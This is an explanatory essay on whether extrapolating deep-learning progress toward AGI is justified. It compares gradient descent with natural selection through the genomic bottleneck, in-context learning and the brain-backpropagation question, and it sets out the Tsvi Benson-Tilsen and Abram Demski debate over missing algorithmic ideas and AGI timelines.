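# Will deep learning converge on what natural selection found? The debate over extrapolating machine-learning progress

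## What does extrapolating deep-learning progress take for granted?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. AI systems have become more able year after year as developers have put more resources into training them, and many forecasts of when AGI will arrive extend that trend until it reaches human ability. Nearly all of these systems come from deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce error. Critics point out that the only general intelligence anyone has studied, the human kind, came from natural selection, and they doubt that training a network will arrive at whatever natural selection built into brains. The strength of this objection depends on what the forecasts assume, and judging that requires a rough understanding of how the training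 works.

### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs an answer. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does. They start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent improves them.

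The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) compare gradient descent to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness, with only a ball to help. You let the ball roll a little, stop it, and let it roll again. Height stands for the network's error on its training examples, and position for the current setting of the weights. At each step, the computer works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, so its landscape had 175 billion dimensions. The ball can come to rest in a hollow that is not the deepest one, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find more than a local low point.

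A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns by predicting text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and gradient descent raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Predicting well takes a good deal of other knowledge. For instance, some web pages quote a French phrase and then translate it. A model that can translate will predict those pages better, and Hanada notes that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, learned to translate to some extent this way, although nobody had trained it to.

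Two further stages usually follow. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, another model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the LLM to give answers that model scores highly. In the second, the LLM is rewarded for passing a check that doesn't depend on human taste, such as getting a sum right or writing a program that passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training on checkable tasks as the dominant way to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, showed that such rewards can produce long chains of reasoning without human preference data.

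All this requires compute, which means computing power or, as a quantity, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The text-prediction stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Companies spend such sums partly because of scaling laws. As a model and its training data grow, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve, which holds over so many orders of magnitude that a developer can forecast the error of a huge run from small ones before paying for it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds that the standard version of the law includes an error floor that no amount of scaling removes. The error also falls slowly. In the measurements that made these laws famous,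 doubling the number of weights cut the error by only about 5%, and Hanada estimates that halving it would take about 10,000 times as many weights. Small cuts still matter over a long text, because the error is measured per word and adds up. If it drops by 0.1, the model assigns a given 100-word passage a probability about 22,000 times higher.

A scaling law of this kind describes only prediction error, not whether a model can run a company or settle an open question in biology. Forecasters have to make the inference from lower error to new abilities themselves.

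### Natural selection as a search

One can also describe natural selection as a search, though nobody conducts it. The candidates are genomes, the inherited DNA instructions that build an organism, and each animal's genome is slightly different. Animals whose genomes make them better at surviving and breeding leave more offspring, and over many generations the population shifts towards those genomes. Saying that evolution "found" something is shorthand for this process.

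A trained network's weights store what it has learned. A genome stores instructions for growing a brain, including the brain's learning algorithm, the procedure by which it changes with experience. It doesn't store what a person goes on to learn, such as French or the layout of the neighbourhood. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points out that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning, but this learning is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in inherited traits carries over. So a good part of what natural selection has accumulated in brains is ways of learning.

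Each genome also faces a long test. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue with fellow researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen imagines a genetic tweak that alters the brain only subtly and benefits its carrier over twenty years of growing up. Natural selection will still favour it, because selection acts on how the whole organism fares. Nothing in the training of a present-day network lasts that long, and critics like him see this as one reason to think deep learning and natural selection arrive at different results.

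### The argument, step by step

Written out, the extrapolation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's abilities have risen steadily as the inputs to training (compute, data and better methods) have grown.
2. Those inputs will go on growing.
3. The abilities that AI still lacks lie on the same path, so more of the same inputs will bring them as well.
4. So AGI arrives at about the time the line reaches human ability.

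There is plenty of evidence for the first premise. Demski roughly compares each model to a student: GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-2 like a middle-school pupil in 2019, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He calls the argument naive and mentions that GPT-4 did very well on the maths section of a college entrance exam but still made mistakes in basic arithmetic. The second premise is about money, chips and electricity. Demski doubts that spending on compute can keep growing at its recent rate beyond 2030 unless something extreme happens. If that growth slows, progress will fall below the extrapolated trend and the predicted date will move later.

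But one can accept both of these premises and still reject the conclusion. Tsvi gives the example of someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and infers that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper on a trailer. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but through several new technologies rather than more horses. The trend was real and people could have kept adding horses, but the forecast fails because adding horses would never have led to hauling a skyscraper. Likewise, he thinks the growing list of tasks that AI systems can do may be no reason, without further argument, to expect them to succeed at truly novel or creative ones.

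Their exchange keeps returning to this third premise, not to whether models have improved. Demski first said that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi replied that the models learn mostly from what people have written, so a stall somewhere in the human range is what one might expect. Demski agreed that this defeats his original argument. He argued instead from the newer training on checkable tasks, where models are judged by a test rather than against a human example and can in principle go well past the best human score.

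A looser reading of the premise concerns the path of the field as a whole and allows any one method to drop out. Scott Alexander defends a version of it in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. If LLMs hit a limit and AGI needs a new paradigm (a family of methods with a different basic architecture or way of learning), he expects the laboratories to go through the candidates they already have, pick one that works, and continue at the same rate from where LLMs stopped. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the idea to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that each technology levels off while the succession of technologies keeps the overall curve exponential.

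Tsvi would partly agree, since he also expects new ideas to keep driving progress. But if progress depends on new ideas, the record of LLMs is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how long each will take. Fisher and Severini believe that disputes over whether AGI will transform society stem more from philosophical disagreements about how technology changes than from disagreements about the technology itself. That seems about right for the looser reading of the third premise. The stricter reading, which concerns what present methods can reach, can be tested by experiment, at least in part.

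### Three senses of convergence

People often express the critics' doubt by saying that deep learning may not "converge" on what natural selection found. "Converge" can mean three different things here, and an argument that works for one meaning may not work for another.

Convergence of ability means that two systems can do the same tasks, regardless of how they work inside. Birds and planes both fly, though birds flap their wings and planes have fixed wings and engines. Kokotajlo builds his case on this example in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. A sceptic in the late 1800s could have accurately listed many things that birds did and no machine could do, such as soaring long distances without flapping, but people still went on to build planes.

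Convergence of representation means that two systems encode the world in similar internal patterns. In a network trained on images, the first layers often learn to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces and objects. Physiologists have known since about 1960 that cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, also respond to edges.

Convergence of learning algorithm means that two systems acquire their knowledge by similar procedures. A network trained on chess games and one trained on novels learn different things, but both update their weights by gradient descent. Whether the brain does anything similar is unsettled. Kokotajlo quotes a friend who thinks the brain is closer to Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. The friend also vaguely remembers a paper arguing for something more like gradient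 descent. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* starts from the premise that the brain and deep networks use fundamentally different types of learning algorithm, and infers that there is no reason to expect the two types to improve with scale in the same way.

The extrapolation requires only that networks converge on the brain's abilities, whether or not they resemble a brain inside. A list of differences between brains and networks is therefore weak evidence against it by itself, and Kokotajlo explains why we should expect such differences whether or not the extrapolation is right. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth harder, so natural selection would have favoured intricate, economical brains even if a big, simple network could do the same job. He asks critics who cite a property of the brain to show both that AGI needs it and that researchers will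 not work it out fairly soon once networks are large enough and train for long enough.

The critics can best meet the first demand by arguing that generality is unlike flight. Flight is a fixed task, whereas general intelligence includes coping with tasks that nobody prepared you for. That largely requires learning, and how well a system learns depends on its learning algorithm. Tsvi contrasts a child, who works out the idea of a chair mostly alone and attaches the word later, with an LLM, which in his view takes the idea from people's text. It is very uncertain whether this difference matters, but if it does, fully matching human ability would require a learning algorithm like the brain's or a different one that is equally good, and the plane would no longer be much of a precedent.

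### The two views, and AI in late 2026

The non-convergence view is that current deep learning probably lacks mechanisms that evolution found and that general intelligence requires. If so, current approaches could keep improving for years without reaching AGI. Tsvi holds a strong form of this view, and the LLM critics Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus hold positions close to it. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

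The scaling view is that more compute, more data and incremental improvements to current methods will reach general intelligence. Some who hold it think training finds mechanisms like those evolution found, and others think it can reach general intelligence without them. Demski leans toward the scaling view, and Kokotajlo has written in its defence, though he calls the case of birds and planes weak evidence. Alexander supports the view more than he holds it, since his forecast is meant to hold even if LLMs fall short. Supporters and critics of the scaling view can differ widely in their forecasts. In the 2025 dialogue, Tsvi quoted Demski's probability of AGI by 2030 as 60%, and gave a probability of under 4% that the leading companies' current work would produce it by then.

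AI has advanced a lot since that exchange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, still listed maths problems that require novel insight among the things AI could not do. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, although people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's newest public model to be "almost" AGI. His definition is narrower than the one used here because it covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, and even among those tasks he finds areas where the model falls well behind people.

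Ordinary office work shows some of the unevenness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In February 2026 the models failed every task that one of its researchers set. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the leading models scored 65% on average against the group's marking scheme. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

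## How does natural selection's search differ from training a network?

Natural selection and gradient descent both work by accumulating small changes that help. But they differ in what they change, how much feedback each trial provides, and what they preserve afterwards. These differences affect whether training is likely to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, or whether people will have to design one.

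### What changes, and what decides whether it stays

Gradient descent computes which way to move each weight and changes the weights directly. Natural selection works only on genomes, and mutations arise whether or not they would help. A mutation affects the brain through development, the process that grows an animal from a single cell. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism. Genes switch each other on and off in a network, and mutation followed by selection sets the strengths of these influences, much as training sets the weights of an artificial network. The paper argues that evolution can improve such an indirect code more easily than it could improve a direct description of the body.

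The feedback differs too. When an LLM trains on text, it gets feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word). *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from AIGI, a research group at Oxford, estimates how much a model can learn from each one. Early in training, the limit is about 16 bits, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Later, the model can guess most words from their context, so it can learn only about 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing a check, provides far less. The model may write over 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether it passed, and that result provides at most one bit. On a task that takes a million tokens, that is at most a millionth of a bit per token.

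These figures are upper limits on how much a model learns. The bits can also differ in value, since knowing whether you solved a problem is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses why reinforcement learning has had growing success with LLMs when, by this count, it should be extremely inefficient. AIGI's best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks developers choose but does little to broaden their abilities. Either way, a count of bits is a poor guide to what a method can achieve.

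Natural selection gets its feedback from how many offspring each animal leaves. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves an upper limit on the information that selection can add in one generation. It measures information by how far selection narrows the outcome compared with chance. If selection fixes the DNA letter at *n* positions, with four possible letters at each, it adds 2*n* bits. The limit grows with population size and with how much individuals differ in their expected number of offspring. Those differences can't be very large, because no animal can have fewer than zero offspring or more than its body can produce. But natural selection can run an enormous number of trials at the same time.

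Training on long pass-or-fail tasks is more like natural selection than text prediction is, in that each long trial yields little information. But the two differ in how much learning they preserve. Pope conservatively estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation. Those updates are lost at death, except for what people pass on through culture. A network in training keeps its weights from one task to the next, and every copy of the finished model starts with everything stored in them.

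In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) describes two nested loops in biology. In the outer loop, evolution shapes the learner over generations. In the inner loop, each animal learns during its own lifetime. An ordinary training run starts from random weights, so it has to accomplish what both loops do at once. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training on labelled examples.

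### How much fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Hledík and his co-authors think it probably holds far less, because much of the sequence is to some degree random. A human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or about 16,000 for every bit the genome can hold.

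The human brain has about 10^11 nerve cells, so specifying which cell a connection leads to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. Zador calculates that listing all 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. He calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Small animals don't face it. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has ample room for a complete wiring list. A mammal's genome can only give rules for growing the wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which would produce a grid of any size.

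The ratio is a weaker guide to how much a brain knows. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) first compared the genome with the number of synapses, then added a correction after a reader objected, because a hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. He still thinks that nearly all of a person's knowledge must come from learning, even on very conservative assumptions. Language gives a simpler argument for the same conclusion. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that genes do not vary with the language people speak, so anything genes store about language has to work for all languages. Even a small LLM with 8 billion weights needs about 12 gigabytes of memory.

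So the genome can't list what a person will know and must instead largely specify how the brain develops and learns. Zador and Byrnes disagree about how much of that specification is a learning algorithm. Zador thinks clever learning explains surprisingly little of what animals do. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and colts walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their own species digs. Byrnes grants that animals are born with impressive instincts but doesn't count these as knowledge, by which he means a web of concepts that supports prediction and planning.

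Byrnes's emphasis seems more relevant to the question of AGI. Zador himself calls humans an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other animal, and nobody is born knowing chemistry. Inborn structure could still matter a great deal by making learning faster. Zador's examples include a rat's tendency to form a mental map of any new place and an infant's ability to tell faces apart soon after birth. In both cases, inherited structure helps the animal learn particular places or faces.

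### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador's laboratory built a model of the bottleneck from two networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A large network did the task, and a much smaller one served as its genome. The small network takes the labels of any two units in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, restarted the large network from that rough copy, and repeated the cycle. They then tested how well the large network performed "at birth", before any further training.

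For recognising handwritten digits, the genome had 1,973 adjustable numbers and the full network had 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The newborn network got 94% of digits right, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one and 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, it still got 79% right. On small colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy at birth, compared with 89% after full training. In a simple video game, performance at birth stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

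Compression also discouraged strange solutions. The team trained a simulated cheetah to move forward as fast as possible, and without the bottleneck it often tumbled on its head or slid along on its back. Cheetahs whose networks had been compressed into a genome ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, these cheetahs adapted much faster than ones that had inherited a full set of weights, which first had to unlearn their strange ways of moving.

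Most importantly here, networks grown from a genome started ahead on the photographs but then improved at the same rate as networks that started from random weights. A genome for digits did not help a network learn to recognise clothing, and the network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. But a genome trained on the photographs helped a network learn house numbers as much as copying all the weights did. On the whole, compression into a genome produced inborn skill rather than a better learning algorithm. The researchers used gradient descent for both loops and left changes to the learning rules for future work. They also fed each trained network's weights back into the genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned, which they admit is biologically unrealistic.

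*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later model whose genome stores a range of likely values for each connection instead of a fixed strength. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks with generated weights matched directly trained networks on two small tasks, and the generated weights were far more compressible. These experiments support Zador's claim that a small genome can encode a lot of ability, but none tests whether a bottleneck leads a search to a general-purpose learner.

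### Three ways to match AI development with evolution

Forecasters who appeal to evolution have to decide which part of AI development corresponds to evolution and which to a lifetime. People have matched them differently, and the choice changes the forecast.

One option is to compare evolution to pretraining, the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text, and a lifetime to what the model then works out while reading a prompt. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, partly accepts this. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to get a system to a point where further learning can start. Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives the model facts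 and also builds small internal circuits that can learn from a prompt.

On this mapping, gradient descent has to discover the learning algorithm, so a cautious forecaster would compare its computing budget with an estimate of the vast amount of computation evolution used. The mapping also allows for a sudden jump, because human abilities grew very quickly by evolution's standards once evolution had produced a good enough inner learner. Pope thinks that jump happened because culture began to carry some of each generation's learning over to the next. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't delete a learner after each small step of an outer search, so he doesn't think a new system could make a comparable jump by retaining learning that was previously lost.

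Byrnes compares a lifetime to a full training run. The genome then corresponds to the program that sets up and trains the network, and the engineers who write that program take the place of evolution. He argues that people normally copy nature this way. The Wright brothers, for example, borrowed ideas from soaring birds but didn't run an evolutionary search over flying machines. He also thinks some programs suit automated design better than others. A program that recognises trucks is too complicated to write by hand but takes little compute to run, so it makes sense to let a computer search for it. A learning algorithm is better suited to human design because it rests on a few general principles and a single trial can take weeks on a supercomputer.

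If Byrnes is right, a missing learning algorithm will come from people's ideas, and we can't predict when from the growth in compute. It could still happen quickly, because researchers don't search blindly. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, collected 568 published tests in which someone removed a major component from a network. Performance improved in 13% of them, whereas he puts the share of helpful mutations in living things at 1 to 6%. He also lists 14 design features that different research groups invented independently at least three times. This evidence is weak, because Spiro reconstructed the biological data from published summaries, and all the improvements in his wider collection came from tests extracted by an LLM, with none among those gathered by hand.

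Karpathy thinks, more broadly, that neither mapping fits well. "We're not building animals," he told Patel. Animals come from evolution and start life with a great deal built in, while LLMs come from imitating what people have put on the internet, and he compares them to ghosts or spirits. In an essay that MarketNews reposted, he still recommends borrowing ideas from animal intelligence. But if LLMs are a different kind of thing, forecasters can't get a timetable or a reliable list of what is missing from the history of evolution. They would have to look at what the systems can do and how fast that is changing. Karpathy bases his own guess of about a decade on some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field succeed or fail.

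Byrnes's mapping seems closest to how laboratories work today, since people write the learning procedure and gradient descent sets the weights. It is weakest for the learning that LLMs do within a prompt, because no engineer wrote that learning procedure.

### Could training build a learner inside the weights?

Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt, a model can do the next one correctly without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Since gradient descent produced the ability, it is a case of meta-learning, or learning to learn. It is also the best candidate so far for an inner loop that arose in training without being designed.

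Nobody is sure how in-context learning works. Karpathy describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to read pairs of numbers that lay on a line, then predict the output for one more input. They found something analogous to the steps of gradient descent inside the trained network. They also showed that a network with weights set by hand can carry out gradient descent as it reads. Karpathy infers that LLMs may run a small version of the procedure internally, though he says he doesn't know.

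The inner loop also stores information very differently. Patel calculates that Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of weight storage for each training token. When the model reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the temporary data to working memory. These figures measure storage capacity, and most of that space may hold nothing useful, but they help explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in the prompt.

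Byrnes doubts that this kind of learning can develop into a full substitute for a human lifetime. His main reason is that the more a network already knows, the less training pushes it to become a good learner. If you reward a network for answering questions about a biology textbook, it can either learn how to learn from the book or already know biology before reading it. This problem didn't arise in evolution because a genome is too small to hold a textbook, so the bottleneck looks like an advantage that LLMs lack. Karpathy has a similar worry, based on experience. He suspects that LLMs rely too heavily on what they remember, and he would like to remove much of their knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and learn.

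Byrnes also objects that developers would have to solve the same problem twice. Gradient descent would have to be able to build an understanding of the world during training, and a completely different procedure inside the network would have to be able to do it again afterwards. He expects developers to find it easier to leave gradient descent running, so that the system keeps updating its weights as it works. He says a person who tried to think without forming new memories would be like an amnesiac.

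He was writing about GPT-3, and the inner loop has improved a lot since. Reasoning models now use tens of thousands of tokens on a single problem, and VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. His doubts about how much a model could work out within a prompt now look too strong. His point about memory has held up better. In October 2025, Karpathy still listed continual learning, the ability to be told something and retain it, among the things AI agents lacked.

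A search can also target the learning procedure itself. In a well-known meta-learning method that Pope discusses, an outer loop searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly, and an inner loop does the learning. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times more compute than the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance, which suggests that the method had mostly found useful features rather than a new way to learn. Pope concludes that laboratories get more from one big training run than from millions of small ones with slightly different designs.

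Byrnes's 2021 observation that people had invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of is no longer a safe generalisation. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team published in *Nature* a reinforcement-learning rule, discovered by automated search, that beat the best hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. The company's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, has LLMs propose changes to computer programs and keeps those that score well on automatic tests. One of its discoveries cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Both searches ran inside frameworks that people had designed, so neither comes close to inventing a brain from scratch, but they weaken the claim that only people can improve how machines learn.

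### Do brains use backpropagation?

If brains learned by something like gradient descent, there would be less for deep learning to miss. Learning in any large network requires working out which connections contributed to a mistake. For example, a monkey that mistakes a stick for a snake might be too ready to see long things as snakes, or bad at telling wood from skin. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which sends the error backwards from the output through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Gradient descent then uses the result to adjust the weights.

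*Brains and backprop*, a blog post from early 2018, argues that whether the brain uses backpropagation should affect forecasts of AGI. If it does, researchers and evolution have converged on the same solution, and AGI may need little more than better engineering. If the brain could have used it but doesn't, evolution probably found something better, and AGI is further off. If nerve cells can't carry it out, its absence from the brain is little evidence of how good it is. This reasoning relies on the strong assumption that evolution would have found the best method available to it.

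Neuroscientists have raised several objections since the 1980s, and the post sets out replies from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning:

- Most learning in the brain has no teacher to supply the right answer. Hinton replies that a network can make its own errors to learn from, for instance by trying to reconstruct its input.
- Nerve cells send all-or-nothing pulses, while backpropagation needs graded values. The average rate of pulses could carry a graded value.
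- One cell would have to signal both what it detects and how it should change. It could use its level of activity for one and the speed at which that level changes for the other.
- Connections in the brain run one way, and the return paths don't mirror them as backpropagation requires. This one led Hinton to give up on the idea for a decade. Then, in 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network can learn about as well when the error travels back through fixed random connections, under certain conditions.

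These replies make it more plausible that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but none is evidence that brains do, so the question remains open. Readers of the post also pointed out that backpropagation is only one way of calculating a gradient, so it may be better to ask whether the brain follows gradients at all. Even if it does, children might still owe much of their speed with language to inherited structure, since two systems with the same learning rule can learn very different things if evolution has already wired one of them.

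## Why do some researchers expect deep learning to miss what evolution found?

Nobody has worked out how the brain learns, so critics of the extrapolation can't identify a specific mechanism that networks lack and have to argue less directly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues from how hard it usually is to find good ideas, and Steven Byrnes argues from the fact that the brain works at all. Both conclude that LLMs lack something essential, but they base very different forecasts on that conclusion.

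### An argument from missing ideas

In the exchange with Demski, Tsvi set out his view in numbered steps. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. General intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, that is, ideas about how to learn and think.
2. A computer system doesn't contain those ideas by default.
3. Evolution found them through a rich search with rich feedback, and people so far have few of them.
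4. There is no strong evidence that current AI has all or most of them.
5. So nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and a forecast should spread the date over many years.

The first step draws on experience with other complicated things, which take more than a large amount of material. A big heap of scrap steel and bolts doesn't form a bridge, and a big vat of amino acids doesn't come alive. Many AI researchers would answer with the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with a lot of compute keep beating systems full of hand-built expertise. Tsvi accepts the lesson as an argument against building in details about, say, vision, but thinks AGI may still need more abstract structure, such as the way different kinds of learning and feedback fit together. He adds that a familiar label can hide how much structure an idea involves. "Self-play" describes both a program playing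 a board game against a copy of itself and what children do, though he thinks children's play contains many more ideas.

Demski agrees that AGI needs further ideas but expects them to be easier to find. He has some support from biology, since Byrnes points out that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, so whatever is special to humans can't amount to very many separate inventions. But the total number of missing ideas could still be large, because humans share older mechanisms with chimpanzees and rats, and today's AI may lack some of those too.

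The second step clearly holds for a blank chip, but less clearly for a trained network, because training is a search and a big enough network surely has some setting of its weights that would do whatever general intelligence requires. Tsvi replies that training also has to be able to reach that setting, and infers that AGI is probably a long way off. Demski has a better objection to this inference. He says the same reasoning would show that bridges are always a long way off, yet they become much more likely once people are trying to build them. Tsvi grants this, but says that to predict when the first bridge will be finished, you need to know what is still unsolved, and that a forecast of a few years ought to come with a working demonstration of the core elements. It is fair to ask that of anyone who gives a narrow range, including someone confident that AGI will come late.

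The third step rests on the contrast between evolution, which tested whole lives, and training, which mostly tests short, similar tasks with a clear right answer. Tsvi adds that developers try methods in small training runs and rarely do big ones, so they mainly notice problems that show up in small runs. He therefore expects AI's abilities to be uneven, strong where feedback comes quickly and weak where thinking takes years to show results. This fits the unevenness that Epoch AI found in late 2026, although a supporter of scaling could also expect some unevenness as AI improves.

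However, the richness of evolution's search doesn't show that a search must be that rich to find the same ideas. Natural selection favored intelligence only when it led to more offspring, everything had to be built from living cells, and every intermediate animal had to survive. Tsvi himself expects people to reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. Nervous systems are roughly 600 million years old, so taken literally that would mean about 600 years. He clearly means it loosely, and a speed-up of a hundred million would mean six years. We can't tell from the history of evolution which figure is closer.

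### The missing update

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. LLMs hold conversations, write programs and pass exams, which looks like strong evidence that they have much of what general intelligence needs. Tsvi thinks that when a machine does something we thought took general intelligence, people consider only that the machine may be more intelligent than we expected. The task may instead have needed less intelligence than we thought, and he calls the failure to consider this possibility the "missing update". In the standard example, chess programs were beating the best human players by the late 1990s, and they did it by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

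An impressive result can become weak evidence of general intelligence once people understand another way to produce it. As an invented example, suppose you once thought that a generally intelligent machine would have a 90% chance of writing a good undergraduate essay, and a machine without general intelligence only a 1% chance. A good essay would then multiply the odds that the machine has general intelligence by 90. If you later decide that a machine without it could write a good essay half the time, the same essay multiplies those odds by only 1.8.

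Tsvi has also compared LLMs to search engines. If someone seeing a search engine for the first time didn't know that people wrote the pages it finds, then retrieving a poem by the American poet Billy Collins would look like an astonishing leap in machine ability. The comparison is unfair to LLMs in one respect, since they can write a working program that appears nowhere in their training data. But it is a useful warning against crediting a machine with thinking done by the people whose text it learned from.

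One reply is that a model could learn from all that text how to think, and not just what people concluded. Tsvi doubts it, because text mostly records the results of thinking. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they made discoveries, but most tidy up their account of the process or leave it out. Readers don't see the false starts or the many small ideas the writer dropped within seconds. Much of the process is hidden even from the thinker. For example, nobody can tell by introspection how long the brain takes to grow new connections after learning something.

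The best objection is again Demski's point about checkable tasks, since a model that trains on them produces its own false starts. Tsvi answered this in 2025 by comparing AI progress to water rising behind a dam because somebody had opened another dam upstream. The upstream water was human text, and that dam was now fully open, so he saw no reason to extrapolate the recent rise. Other dams might open, but nobody knew how many there were or when they would open. Progress since then counts against a strong version of this argument. Models kept improving quickly, and in November 2026 AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so either models could still gain more from human text or another source of progress replaced it sooner than he expected.

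### Is "creativity" too vague to test?

Tsvi's main evidence that ideas are missing is that LLMs do badly on truly novel or creative tasks. Demski worries that this is a "god of the gaps" argument, a term from theology for seeing God in whatever science hasn't yet explained. People can similarly keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. But a very literal definition is too broad, because it would make a pocket calculator creative whenever it multiplied two numbers that nobody had multiplied before.

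Tsvi loosely defines an idea as "originary" if you are the source of your own grasp of it, even if someone else had it first. A child who works out the concept of a chair has an originary idea, but a student who copies a brand-new theorem from the board doesn't. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on how someone got an idea, and an outside observer usually sees only the result. Tsvi also distrusts benchmarks because they favour short tasks with clear scoring, where he expects AI to be strong. This distrust follows from his theory, but it also means that the easiest evidence to collect can hardly count against him.

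He did make some predictions. In 2025 he said that over the next few years LLMs probably wouldn't do any of the following:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those people invent
- do insightful science on their own
- match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data

He later thought he should perhaps have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data. He had in mind an LLM trained on about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by the age of 40. The first two predictions depend on what counts as "interesting", "insightful" and "on their own". A proof of an old conjecture for which people chose the problem and the first strategies doesn't clearly refute either prediction.

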